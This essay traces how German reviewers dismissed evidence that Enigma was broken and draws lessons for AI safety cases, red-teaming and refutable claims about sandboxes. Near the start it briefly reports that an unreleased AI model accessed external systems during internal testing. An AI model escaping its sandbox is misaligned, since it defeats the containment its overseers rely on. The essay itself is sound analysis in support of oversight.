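# How institutions explain away evidence that their safeguards have failed, and the lessons for AI safety cases

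## Security reviews, safety cases and the Enigma machine

A security review is an inquiry by or for an organisation into whether one of its safeguards still works. A safeguard is a measure the organisation takes to prevent a stated harm. Examples include a cipher, which keeps an enemy from reading radio orders, and a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a company runs an AI model to keep it from acting on outside systems. Organisations that review their own safeguards sometimes clear them despite good evidence that they have failed. The best-known case is Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher their radio traffic in the Second World War. Polish and then British codebreakers read large parts of that traffic. *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff's history of signals intelligence on both sides, describes how German experts blamed the leaks on every other possible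 source, including their own radio operators, while one inquiry after another concluded that the cipher was secure.

Even an intelligent reviewer would find it hard to tell whether a cipher has been broken. Suppose a convoy slips past a line of waiting submarines. The enemy may have read the order that placed them there. Or an aircraft may have spotted one of them, a shore station may have taken a bearing on its radio, a prisoner may have talked, or the convoy may simply have changed course because of the weather. These other things happen all the time in war, whether or not the cipher is sound, so a reviewer who dismisses any single case as evidence of a broken cipher will usually be right.

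An anomaly is an observation that would be surprising if the safeguard worked as claimed. The convoy is a weak anomaly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a much stronger one. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing, and the company then tightened its sandboxing.

Some organisations appoint a red team, people or systems whose job is to test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, instead of waiting for anomalies. A navy could do this by giving its own analysts a month of its encrypted traffic without the keys. A security review that only asks the cipher's designers for their opinion has no red team.

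A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and researchers are now adapting them to AI. For example, a company might argue that a model may run overnight without supervision because its sandbox has no route to the internet, and cite as evidence that a red team looked for a route and found none. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments and evidence used in such cases, including containment (keeping a model's actions within a set environment) and red-teaming.

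Whether anyone can use a safety case to discover a failure depends on the wording of its claims. A refutable claim includes the observations that would show it to be false. "The sandbox is secure" includes none, so a safety case could instead claim that "no program in the sandbox can open an outside connection, and one such connection in the network log disproves this."

An enemy can defeat a cipher through physical compromise or cryptanalysis. Physical compromise means getting hold of keys or equipment by capture, theft or betrayal. Cryptanalysis means working out the key from the messages. Issuing a new key list solves the problem of a stolen one but does not protect against cryptanalysis.

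### How Enigma worked

Arthur Scherbius's firm sold Enigma in the 1920s as a portable machine for commercial secrets. According to Ratcliff, the firm's advertising already emphasized that the machine had more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. The German navy adopted a modified version in 1926, and the army soon followed.

The machine had a keyboard of 26 letters and a panel of 26 lamps. When the clerk pressed a key, the lamp for the cipher letter lit up. The current ran from the key through a plugboard, through three rotors from right to left, and into a reflector, which sent it back through the rotors by another path and through the plugboard again to the lamp. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each face, joined by fixed, scrambled wiring. The right-hand rotor advanced one place at every keystroke and occasionally moved its neighbour, much as in a car's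 odometer, so pressing the same key again would normally light a different lamp.

The plugboard was a panel of 26 sockets on the front of the machine. A cable between two sockets swapped those two letters, both before and after the rotors. Miller (2019) notes in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* that the Germans standardised on ten cables from 1941, which left six letters unswapped. Unlike the rotors, the plugboard did not move during a message.

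Because of this circuit, if A lit G, then at the same setting G lit A, so a receiver with an identically set machine could type in the cipher text and read off the original. The circuit also meant that no letter could ever be enciphered as itself. Thimbleby (2016), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, describes how a codebreaker exploited this. An Italian soldier who had to send a dummy message did not bother to invent one and pressed a single key over and over. Mavis Lever, at the British codebreaking centre of Bletchley Park, noticed that the intercept contained no L, guessed that the message was nothing but Ls, and reconstructed its key.

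All stations on a network set up their machines from a common list, the daily key, which specified which rotors to use, in what order, how to set the movable ring on each rotor, and which letters to connect on the plugboard (Wilcox, 2024, *Solving the Enigma*). The rotors' starting position changed with every message. The sending clerk chose it and communicated it to the receiver using letters called the message indicator. In Wilcox's example, the clerk sends HIT unencrypted, sets the rotors to HIT and types the real starting position, LER, twice, which comes out as KOSRLB. The receiver sets the rotors to HIT, types KOSRLB, sees LERLER light up, and moves the rotors to LER.

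The clerk sent the three letters twice because radio reception was poor. But the repetition also meant that the first and fourth cipher letters always hid the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Polish mathematicians built their solution of the 1930s on that pattern. (It also helped that clerks liked combinations such as HIT and LER.)

### The key count

How many settings would an enemy have to try? For the army machine the sum has three parts.

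The clerk picked three rotors out of five and chose their order, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, so there were 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 combinations of starting positions.

*Counting the Possible Plugboard Settings* first treats the ten plugboard cables as if each had a different colour. The first cable can join any 2 of 26 letters, the second any 2 of the remaining 24, and so on down to the tenth, which joins 2 of the last 8. Multiplying the number of choices for each cable gives 26! / (6! × 2¹⁰), where 26! means 26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1. The real cables had no colours, so this counts each setting 10! times, once for every order of the cables. Dividing by 10! gives 150,738,274,937,250 settings, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

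Altogether:

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys.

A machine that tried a million keys a second would need about five million years to try them all. Miller also counts the ring settings and gets a larger figure, about 10²³. When he includes every possible rotor and reflector wiring, the total is 3 × 10¹¹⁴.

Miller quotes a German cryptographer who had investigated this question and concluded that, "when the distribution of keys is correctly handled", the system "must be regarded as virtually incapable of solution". The condition makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because anyone who found signs that the enemy was reading the traffic could attribute them to mishandled keys rather than to the machine.

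The arithmetic was correct, but it measures the work of an enemy who tries the keys one by one, which a competent enemy would not do. A simple pencil-and-paper cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet always stands for one other letter, has 26! keys, or around 4 × 10²⁶. That is about two and a half million times as many as the army Enigma had, yet people solve such ciphers for fun by counting how often each letter appears.

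Of two versions of the machine, the one with the higher count could even be the less secure. By Miller's figures, thirteen cables, which swap every letter, allow about 7.9 × 10¹² pluggings, a nineteenth as many as ten cables allow. Yet *enigma design flaws* argues that thirteen cables would have been better for the Germans, because codebreaking gets harder as the plugboard swaps more letters, and early Polish methods relied on the letters it left unswapped.

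### Cribs and the bombe

At the start of the war the Germans changed how they sent their indicators, and the Polish methods that depended on them stopped working. Alan Turing, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, wanted a method that such a change could not break, so he based it on cribs, which are stretches of plain text that a codebreaker guesses are in a message. Military traffic is full of them. O'Reilly's *Appendix I. Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up* mentions a German weather station that sent a message at seven every morning that always opened with the same words about the weather in the Bay of Biscay.

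To find where the crib belonged, the codebreakers slid it along the cipher text and discarded every position where a letter would have been enciphered as itself. In a worked example in *The Enigma* (Pommerening, 1999), the German for "High Command of the Armed Forces" fits at only one of the first twelve positions.

The next step was a way to test rotor settings without knowing the plugboard settings. The crib might match S with A at one point in the message, A with X at another, X with V at a third and V with S at a fourth, so that the four letters form a loop. For any given rotor setting, a codebreaker can guess the plugboard partner of S, and the rotor wiring then determines the partners of A, X, V and finally S again. If S now has a different partner from the one guessed, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses fail, the rotor setting is wrong for every one of the 150 million million possible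 pluggings.

The bombe ran this test electrically on all 26 guesses at once. A single loop let too many wrong settings through, so the first design needed cribs with at least three loops. An extra circuit by Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman relaxed that requirement. Only the rotor settings remained to be searched. There were 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 of them, which Carter's *The Turing Bombe* gives as a little over one million.

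That was a manageable amount of work. According to Carter, a bombe took about 18 minutes to run through all 17,576 positions. It could test three rotor orders at once, so one machine could get through all sixty in around six hours, plus the time for changing the drums. A typical crib produced about four false alarms per rotor order, which the staff weeded out by hand. By the end of the war the British had more than 200 bombes. Pommerening calls the plugboard an "illusory complication" because it accounted for nearly all of the key count but slowed the codebreakers only slightly.

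Enigma still offered some protection. The bombe needed a crib to work, and the German navy, which had more rotors and stricter habits, kept its traffic secure for longer. According to a Bletchley report cited by Ratcliff, codebreakers in mid-November 1944 were solving 77 percent of air force traffic but only 18 percent of army traffic, which a change of call signs was making harder to solve. The two services used keys of the same form, so the number of possible keys does not explain the gap.

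The German experts reasoned that trying every key was hopeless, and Thimbleby finds it strange that they never concluded that an enemy would therefore look for another way in.

### How much an anomaly should count

The standard measure of how strongly an observation indicates failure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the safeguard has failed divided by its probability if the safeguard has not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of failure unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten.

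Codebreakers at Bletchley Park used the same idea. Good (1979), who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing called the quantity a "factor" and that in most of that year's applications it simplified to a likelihood ratio. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper published decades later, explains the factor with an example. In the example, one man in five dies of heart failure, two-thirds of those men die in their beds, and a quarter of all other men do, though Turing adds that these figures are no doubt hopelessly inaccurate. If a man has died in his bed, the factor for heart failure is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by this factor gives 2 to 3, so the probability of heart failure rises from 20 percent to 40 percent, and some other cause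 is still more likely.

We then learn that the man's father died of heart failure, which has a ratio of 2.4, and that the man slept on the ground floor, which has a ratio of 10. If the three facts are independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, the ratios multiply to 64, and the odds become 16 to 1 in favour. Somebody who explained away the bed, the father and the bedroom one at a time, closing the file after each, would never have reached those odds.

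The starting odds matter just as much. A reviewer who mistakes the number of possible keys for a measure of security might start at a trillion to one against a break. That reviewer would need forty independent anomalies, each twice as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher as if it is not, just to reach even odds.

People also tend to estimate only one half of the ratio. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's radio intelligence service, was still defending Enigma in 1970, partly because he thought the Allies would never have kept quiet about breaking it. Ratcliff reports that the length of their silence convinced him. But governments that had broken the cipher and wanted to keep that secret would also be expected to stay silent, as the British did until 1974.

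During the war the Allies deliberately tried to hide the evidence that they had broken Enigma. Their commanders could act on a decrypt only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing, could serve as a cover story. Thimbleby describes aircraft flying over a target so that the Germans would think reconnaissance had found it. When the cover story worked, what the Germans saw was about as likely with a secure cipher as with a broken one.

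Turing cautions in his paper that all such calculations compare only the theories somebody has thought of, and that there may be others "not yet suggested". A German reviewer who compared treason with an enemy trying 10²⁰ keys would have correctly chosen treason as the more likely of the two.

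## 1939–1942: German reviews after the Polish break and the first naval losses

Within weeks of invading Poland in September 1939, the Germans found the first strong evidence that an enemy was reading Enigma. In *Der Fall WICHER*, an article that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, Meyer writes that German cryptanalysts found decrypts among captured Polish papers. These were the plain text of messages that German stations had sent in cipher. Decrypts are stronger evidence than a convoy's change of course, which can have many causes, because an enemy who holds the text of an enciphered message has either solved it or got the text or the key from somebody else.

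### The Wicher affair

The Germans later called the matter "Wicher", which was the Polish cover name for the work.

There were hints before the war that Enigma could be broken. A member of the German army's signals intelligence service told Allied interrogators that Austrian codebreakers had worked out Enigma settings before Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and had occasionally read German traffic. Meyer finds no sign that this alarmed anyone. When Germany moved into Czechoslovakia, Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces high command, visited the head of the Czech codebreaking bureau in Prague but had orders not to question him in detail.

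The Polish cipher bureau in Warsaw had time to destroy records and get its key people out, but the Germans still learned that one of its sections had worked under extraordinary secrecy. They also found a salary list showing unusually high pay for two mathematics students from Posen. Buggisch (1945), in *Homework by Wachtmeister Dr. Otto Buggisch of OKH/Chi and OKW/Chi*, which he wrote for the Allies in a prison camp, recalls that this led to a "somewhat vague supposition" that the two had solved Enigma. The Germans could not find either of them. Soon afterwards, he adds, "our people calmed down again".

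Some of the decrypts may have been naval. Lieutenant Colonel Mettig, a former head of the army's codebreaking agency, said that three of them came from a German cruiser in Spanish waters in 1937, during the civil war there. Borowiak and Grajek, in *Enigma History and an Unexpected Treasure Trove*, also describe three deciphered German naval messages in a captured Polish archive, which German intelligence disregarded. Mettig is not an ideal witness. He took over the agency only in November 1941, and his interrogators noted in TICOM's *History and Achievements of Cryptographic Section of the OKH* that his memory was reasonably good but his grasp of technical matters weaker. (TICOM, the Target Intelligence Committee, collected what the Allies could learn about German codebreaking at the end of the war.)

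The Germans also caught a group of Poles in Czechoslovakia and sent two men to question them, according to TICOM's *Report on the Interrogation of Wilhelm Fenner* (1946). The Poles maintained that they had broken Enigma, but the questioners came back without any details of the method. Buggisch instead remembered the arrest of a few junior staff in Warsaw, whom the Germans soon released. Meyer thinks the Poles' strict secrecy was decisive throughout. The officers who eventually talked had been too senior to know how the work was done, while the young mathematicians who did know had escaped or gone unrecognised.

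The Germans knew that somebody had obtained the text, but not how. A traitor might have sold the keys. This was plausible because in Paris in 1940, German searchers found papers showing that French intelligence had bought information about the keys to another German cipher, in about 1931 to 1933, from a man inside the high command. The Germans never traced him. Careless clerks might instead have sent many messages at the same machine setting. Codebreakers call such a set of messages a depth, and with enough of them, about thirty according to German studies, they can recover the text without solving the machine. Finally, the Poles might have solved Enigma itself.

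The Polish break relied on both treason and cryptanalysis. The French passed stolen key material to the Poles, who used it to reconstruct the rotor wiring. After that, the Polish mathematicians could find keys themselves. A reviewer who had caught the traitor could have correctly explained how the break began, but still would not have known that the Poles no longer needed him.

### The army's study and the repairs of 1940

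In the winter of 1939–1940 three army mathematicians, Pietsch, Steinberg and Böhm, studied the machine's security. They concluded that enciphering the message indicator twice was a weakness, because in certain cases an enemy could use the pairs of matching letters to recover the daily key.

According to Buggisch, to break the cipher the enemy would need "either a special deciphering machine" or a long operation on Hollerith equipment, which sorted and counted punched cards. The reviewers doubted that the Poles had "carried out so great a task".

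In his account, the punched-card operation "need only be performed once", a detail that should have worried them more than it did. Until September 1938 all the army clerks on a network enciphered their indicators at the same basic setting, and a day's doubled indicators formed chains of letters. The plugboard changed which letters were in the chains but not how long the chains were. A codebreaker could therefore list the chain lengths for every rotor setting in advance and look up each new day in the list. With the three rotors then in use, the list would have 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 entries, which would be tedious to compile but feasible for a small office. The Poles compiled such a catalogue. Ratcliff describes how they also linked several copies of the rotors to make the first "bombes", which tested possible solutions much faster than people could.

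The German mathematicians correctly described the machinery an attacker would have to build, then judged that the Poles had not built it. They had no direct evidence about Polish machinery either way, but they did have Polish decrypts, which were much more likely to turn up if the Poles had built it than if they had not.

To their credit, they got the weakness fixed anyway. The clerk now typed the starting position once instead of twice, which eliminated the telltale pairs. The message in Wilcox's example would have opened with HIT KOS instead of HIT KOSRLB. Meyer reports that the army also went from six plugboard cables to ten at about the same time. This multiplied the number of possible plugboard settings, previously 100,391,791,500, by about 1,500 and cut the number of unswapped letters from fourteen to six.

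The dates are uncertain. Buggisch dates the new indicator procedure to the beginning of 1940, a British history that Meyer cites dates it to April, and *Case 'Wicher'* (2014), an article based on the war diary of the army's codebreaking agency, dates it to May. Miller dates the ten cables to 1941.

The repairs stopped the Polish method but left the rest of the machine as it was. It still never enciphered a letter as itself, the plugboard still stayed fixed during a message, and weather stations still opened their reports with the same words. The British bombe relied on these weaknesses, and the first one went into service that same year. The extra cables hardly hindered it. Ratcliff writes that Bletchley Park read the air force's general key almost constantly from early 1940 to the end of the war.

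Meyer says the captured decrypts alarmed the Germans, who studied the machine and changed the procedure. But TICOM's *Wachtmeister Otto Buggisch* (1945), the record of an interrogation that August, attributes the change to "theoretical work alone". According to the record, the Warsaw evidence amounted to a few scattered bits, colleagues "pooh-poohed" the idea of a solution, and definite proof came only in 1943 or 1944. Three months later, Buggisch wrote that the rumour of a solution had started with captured clear texts of German cipher messages. By his own account, he first met the mathematicians at the end of 1940, so his description of their reaction to the fall of Warsaw is second-hand. *Case ‘Wicher’* accepts the theoretical explanation, but the agency's diaries for 1939 and 1940, which might settle the question, were not available for that article.

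### How close the army's analysts came

The army kept working on the problem. *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) reprints the agency's records from 1941 onwards. Early that year the agency reviewed the studies of December 1939 and January 1940, corrected some minor points and upheld the conclusions.

By April its analysts could work out the rotor settings of an Enigma if they already knew the rotor wiring and the plugboard. They typed the letter E repeatedly to produce a long strip of cipher letters, then slid an intercepted message along the strip. At the right position, the two match wherever the original text had an E, which is 15 to 20 percent of the time in German. Anywhere else, they match about one time in 26. A 60-letter message would therefore have nine to twelve matches at the right position, compared with two or three elsewhere. By July they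 could also recover the plugboard from about 200 letters if they knew the rotor settings.

An enemy starts out knowing neither, so neither method was a break. Bletchley Park got past this difficulty with cribs, which are guesses at part of a message's text. The German analysts tried to solve Enigma without cribs, using only letter frequencies and knowledge of the machine, which was a harder problem than the British faced. Their failure was therefore little evidence of whether the British had succeeded.

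The German cryptanalysts also had few real messages to study. According to Meyer, the armed services did not let them monitor German traffic, so the Wicher study had to assume how the machine was used. The analysts did not know how often clerks chose lazy settings or how many messages began with stock phrases. By then the Poles had been reading German traffic for years and knew far more about German habits than the German reviewers did.

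The diary for January 1942 suggests what the reviewers missed. The agency had obtained captured Russian intercepts of messages in a German army hand cipher, and it showed that the messages could be solved in four hours. This was a proper red-team test, and it was possible because the enemy had collected the messages. The surviving entries for 1941 and 1942 mention no such test of the military Enigma.

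### Who knew about the decrypts

Captain Kempe of the army had the captured Polish papers. Fenner, at the high command, was on bad terms with Kempe and never saw them. Kempe told him only that the papers made it clear the Poles had broken Enigma. Fenner had helped develop the plugboard and was as well placed as anybody to say what the papers meant. TICOM recorded that in 1946 he was still unwilling to accept the Polish success as a fact. He thought the Poles might occasionally have been lucky with messages in depth.

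Meyer believes that the navy never heard of the affair, and he mentions a 1940 directive of Hitler's that restricted secret knowledge so tightly that people who needed it did not get it. He is probably wrong about the navy, or at least too sweeping. *Case ‘Wicher’* quotes the army's war diary for April 1942, when two naval officers, Stummel and Singer, met the army mathematician Pietsch and officials of military intelligence to discuss Wicher and asked for closer cooperation with the army on Enigma. The navy therefore knew by the spring of 1942, but neither the article nor the diary shows that it knew in 1940 or 1941, when it was holding its own inquiries. If Mettig was right about the cruiser, the army held naval decrypts all that time.

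The same diary contradicts Buggisch, who said the whole matter rested from 1940 until 1943 or 1944. In February 1942, more than two years after the fall of Warsaw, the agency received deciphered German messages from the Polish files. It was asked to find out whether the Poles had obtained them through treason or cryptanalysis and, if cryptanalysis, which cipher had been broken. In July its head went with an intelligence official to question imprisoned Polish staff officers. Some were the wrong people and others knew nothing useful. The officers admitted only to having solved a hand cipher.

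The Germans did not identify the people who could have told them more. In France in 1940 they had arrested two Polish officers without realising that both had held senior posts in the Warsaw bureau. Several of the bureau's codebreakers were still in France, and *The Poles and Enigma after 1940* (Dermot Turing, 2018) describes how they kept working on Enigma there without the new British machinery. The Germans reopened the case in 1943.

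### The naval inquiries of 1940 and 1941

The navy had reasons to think that the army's problems did not apply to it. It had dropped the doubled indicator in May 1937, when it introduced an indicator book and separate tables for enciphering the indicators. It also gave its clerks more rotors to choose from. Above all, its doctrine assumed that machines would be captured at sea. Meyer explains that the navy relied on the changeable plugboard, which it considered unbreakable, to keep messages safe afterwards.

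This is a sensible way to design a cipher, but it also shaped the inquiries that followed. If the navy assumes that an enemy cannot read its messages without the current key list, investigators looking into a leak will only check whether the enemy has that list.

The first alarms came in 1940. After the British sank U-13 off the English east coast at the end of May and picked up survivors, the naval communications service had to consider whether the boat's cipher papers had survived too. It thought this unlikely because crews had orders to destroy their papers and the navy printed key lists in water-soluble ink. In other cases the worry was justified. Meyer notes that the British had captured two of the navy's additional rotors by early 1940. French Admiralty files that the Germans captured that summer then reassured the navy. They showed that British experts had come to France to help attack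 naval Enigma and that neither country had succeeded. The files were good evidence about the past, but not about what the British would manage with bombes a year later.

The next inquiry followed the loss of the battleship Bismarck in May 1941. Over the following weeks the Royal Navy found and sank or captured many of the tankers and supply ships that Germany had stationed in the Atlantic. Losing so many ships so quickly was a strong anomaly, and Rear Admiral Kurt Fricke of the naval war staff investigated it. He considered captured cipher papers, spies and radio direction-finding as possible causes, and found no proof that the British had broken the cipher.

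Fricke had good reason to suspect captured papers. In May the British had taken key material from a weather ship and from the submarine U-110 without the Germans finding out, and they used it to read naval traffic in June. Captured papers, the navy's favourite theory, were then roughly the correct explanation, but that changed over the summer. By Ratcliff's account, Bletchley Park read the navy's Home Waters key from 1 August 1941 until the end of the war, far longer than any captured key list could have lasted.

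The October inquiry followed a capture that the German navy did know about. On 27 August 1941, U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft south of Iceland. The crew had time to destroy the Enigma machine and the secret papers, but the British kept the boat. *Report on the German Submarine of the U-570 Class* (1941), by the US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI), shows how thoroughly the British and Americans examined it. Two American officers inspected the boat in an Icelandic fjord from 23 to 26 September, talked to the temporary British crew, and brought back photographs and plans.

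A few days later, a British submarine turned up in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where German submarines had arranged to meet. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not believe it was there by chance. He suspected that either the cipher had been compromised or someone had talked.

Vice Admiral Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications, was responsible for determining whether the cipher was secure, so the officers who ran it were also the ones reporting on it. The navy's evaluation, the subject of *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985), concluded that there was no problem.

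U-570 was a convenient case to investigate because the worst outcome was limited. Even if the crew had failed to destroy everything, a boat carried key lists for only a short period, and the enemy would be shut out again once those lists ran out. Heinz Bonatz, the former naval intelligence chief, was still making this argument in 1970. Ratcliff quotes his assurance that the navy had taken "all necessary measures" in case a machine fell into enemy hands.

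But a capture in late August cannot explain the loss of the supply ships in June, or anything that happened after the lists expired. Explaining the June losses as well would have required at least two separate captures, or one capture and a run of bad luck. The reviewers could therefore have predicted in October that, if U-570 was the source, suspicious encounters would stop when the new keys came into force. If the encounters continued, that would have been a reason to take cryptanalysis seriously.

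They would soon have had a result. On 22 November a British cruiser caught the raider Atlantis refuelling a submarine in the South Atlantic, and on 1 December another cruiser caught the supply ship Python, which was also refuelling submarines. These two further encounters are strong evidence against explaining the losses by a compromise that should have ended weeks before. They do not prove that the cipher was broken, because direction-finding or luck could also account for them.

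### The fourth rotor

In February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic got a better machine. The navy had designed a narrower reflector, which left room in the existing case for a fourth rotor. This rotor did not turn during a message, but the clerk could set it to any of 26 positions.

The fourth rotor made a codebreaker's search much longer. Naval clerks already chose three rotors out of eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders, compared with 60 for the army. At the speed Carter gives for the bombe, 18 minutes for three rotor orders, one machine would take about 34 hours to try them all. Repeating that for each of the fourth rotor's 26 positions would take more than five weeks, and the key changed long before then. Bletchley Park could not keep up without some way to narrow the search, and it could not read the U-boats' main key again until December.

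A repair can work even when the people making it have misunderstood the failure. The German navy did not believe its cipher had been broken, yet its changes shut the enemy out for ten months. Meyer calls the German efforts of these years "somewhat blind" because they guarded against capture and betrayal, but he grants that they made the cryptanalysts' work much harder.

The change was also an unplanned experiment. If the British had been reading the old cipher, convoys should have become worse at avoiding submarines from February onwards. Sinkings did rise steeply in 1942, but the United States had just entered the war, and in January the U-boats had begun to attack poorly protected ships along the American coast. Those attacks would have raised the figures even without a new rotor. A fair test would have had to compare how often mid-Atlantic convoys alone evaded a patrol line before and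 after the change.

The British were able to read the U-boat traffic again partly because of another capture. In October 1942 sailors from a British destroyer took the current weather codebook from the sinking U-559, which gave Bletchley Park a supply of cribs. The submarines sent their short weather reports to shore stations that had only three-rotor machines, so clerks set the fourth rotor to the one position where it had no effect. The bombes could therefore ignore that rotor for those messages. Once the codebreakers had the three-rotor part of the day's key, they had only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to try for the rest of the traffic.

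## 1943–1945: U-boat losses, an agent's report and a German analyst's solution

By May 1943 the Allies had enough ships and aircraft in the Atlantic to hunt submarines as well as avoid them, and they used decrypted orders to decide where to hunt. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a US Navy history of codebreaking in the Atlantic, reports that by August the Allies had destroyed nearly all the submarines that Germany used to refuel others at sea. It also reports that half the boats that reached the Caribbean and Brazil that summer did not return.

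U-boat headquarters blamed Allied radar, and repeated this to the boats at sea along with generous promises of countermeasures. The explanation was plausible because it was partly right: Allied aircraft did carry better radar, and losses would have risen with or without codebreaking. But radar only detects a submarine that is already within range, so a pilot can't use it to choose which part of an ocean to search. Total losses were therefore weak evidence about whether the cipher was secure. Losses at refuelling meetings were better evidence, because headquarters and the boats had to arrange the place and time by radio.

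### August 1943

At the start of August, headquarters was trying to rescue the crew of U-604, which an aircraft had crippled off Brazil. On 1 August another submarine, U-185, radioed where it would meet the damaged boat, and the Allies read the message the same day. On 4 August the German navy's radio intelligence service, the B-Dienst, passed on a report of a submarine motionless on the surface about fifty nautical miles from the meeting place.

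Aircraft prevented that meeting. Headquarters arranged new ones and sent a third boat, U-172, but another aircraft interrupted the transfer before U-172 could take its share of the crew. The naval staff concluded that enemy planes were searching the whole area systematically.

As a precaution, headquarters still told U-172 on 12 August to propose a place farther north, using disguised map squares and cipher settings that only officers held. This slowed the Allies, who needed eight days to read the proposal. They sank U-185 anyway on its voyage home, at a refuelling meeting whose location they had known from decrypts for three days. Meyer writes that the Germans later reviewed their meetings at sea and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August. The Germans considered a broken cipher only a "tentative" possibility.

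On 10 August, the navy received a report from the Swiss station of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. According to the report, which *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014) reproduces, the enemy had been deciphering German naval codes for several months and was reading all operational orders to the U-boats. The source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. It is unclear whether this person was a German agent or had only talked to Swiss officials, but according to Meyer, the Abwehr considered the source its best in Washington.

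The navy's cipher security section replied that continuous reading of the cipher was out of the question, though the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken submarine. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* quotes the naval staff's war diary for that day, in which the staff called the claim "very improbable" but added that it was once again making "a most careful check and investigation".

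The security section's objection to "continuous" had some merit. The Allies were having trouble with the U-boat keys that month, and the fast American bombes for the four-rotor machine only came into use in September. But the navy needed to know whether the enemy, even without reading every order, was reading enough of them soon enough to turn up at the meetings. Rejecting the agent's exaggerated claim didn't answer that question.

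The cryptanalysts at the armed forces high command might have given a second opinion. Meyer says they never heard about the report, because of Hitler's 1940 directive on secrecy.

### How the emergency key worked

The navy responded to the agent's report with an emergency key change under the keyword "Andromeda". The procedure had existed for some time. Each boat carried a sealed, labelled envelope. When headquarters radioed the label, the holder opened the envelope and used the letters of a different word inside to alter every key on the printed list until further notice.

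*Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* gives an example from a British codebreaking history in which the word in the envelope is DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the clerk adds 4 to the number of each rotor, starting again at 1 after 8. Rotors 2, 7 and 5 become 6, 3 and 1. A, N and Z shift the three ring settings from BYL to CML. I is the ninth letter, so every letter in the plugboard list moves nine places, and a cable that would have joined A to F now joins J to O.

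Suppose the enemy has captured the key list but not the envelope. He has to try 8 possible shifts of the rotor numbers and 26 possible shifts of the plugboard, which makes 208 combinations. The British history grants that this might be tiresome. For a completely unknown key he would face 336 rotor orders and around 150 million million pluggings, so the keyword gave much less protection than a new key list would have. (If he had salvaged the envelope along with the list, it gave none. Meyer mentions later versions that relied on a word known only to an officer on board.)

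An enemy who works out the key from the messages does not need the list. After the shift, the day's key is still an ordinary Enigma key, so a bombe with a good crib can find it as before.

Andromeda, like the expiry of U-570's key lists in 1941, gave the navy a chance to test its theory that the enemy had captured a list. Allied forces kept appearing at the meetings through the autumn and winter. To keep the theory, the navy would have had to suppose that the enemy was repeatedly capturing new lists, along with the new keywords.

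According to Meyer, the naval high command conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, because Allied forces had attacked with no visible sign of how they had found their targets. But it maintained that the enemy could have done this only with all the cipher material and the keyword, obtained by capture or betrayal.

The navy also took precautions against direction-finding. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the U-boat command's diary, contains an order from early September 1943 for boats to use alternative frequencies when reporting their passage in or out. This might have made bearings harder to take, but it didn't protect the contents of messages the enemy intercepted.

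Some U-boat officers suspected more than their headquarters did. In September the Americans found a coded message in a letter from the captured commander of U-199, which had been sunk off Rio de Janeiro while trying to arrange a meeting. In the message he blamed "betrayal" because the enemy had known the meeting point. It is unclear whether the letter reached Germany.

### The Polish officers are questioned again

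In 1943 General Fellgiebel ordered a new round of questioning in the Wicher affair, the army's inquiry into the Polish decrypts found in 1939. This time the navy sent representatives to some of the sessions.

The closest thing to a breakthrough came from the two senior officers of the Warsaw bureau whom the Germans had arrested in France in 1940 without recognising them. In 1943 or 1944, in a Hamburg prison camp, they volunteered that Poland had read at least some of the German army's Enigma traffic for several years before the war. They also used the name Wicher, which matched the earlier evidence. The army sent its mathematician Pietsch to question them.

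Meyer's two German witnesses disagree about whether the Poles talked. Buggisch, the army cryptanalyst, remembered that they did so willingly, because after so many years they saw no point in keeping the secret. Mettig, his former chief, said that they refused, and that the Abwehr had spoiled the interrogation by letting them spend several days together beforehand. Buggisch's version fits better with what the Germans evidently learned.

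The officers said that a sudden German change had ended the Polish success, but they couldn't remember when. The army had added plugboard cables in the late 1930s and changed the message indicators in 1940. Without a date, the Germans could not tell which change had stopped the Poles. The officers could not explain the Polish method either, and Pietsch, as Buggisch put it, "did not bother" to find out more. Other German cryptanalysts preferred to think that careless clerks had sent too many messages at the same setting. The Germans concluded that the Poles had read some traffic years earlier, but that there was no current threat and no need for further action.

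This was reasonable for the old Polish method, which the 1940 repair had stopped. But in 1940 the army's reviewers had also been reassured by their doubt that the Poles had carried out so large a task. Now two men who had run sections of the Polish bureau told them that the Poles had done it. If a small country had managed that before the war, the Germans had reason to ask what Britain and the United States might have built since.

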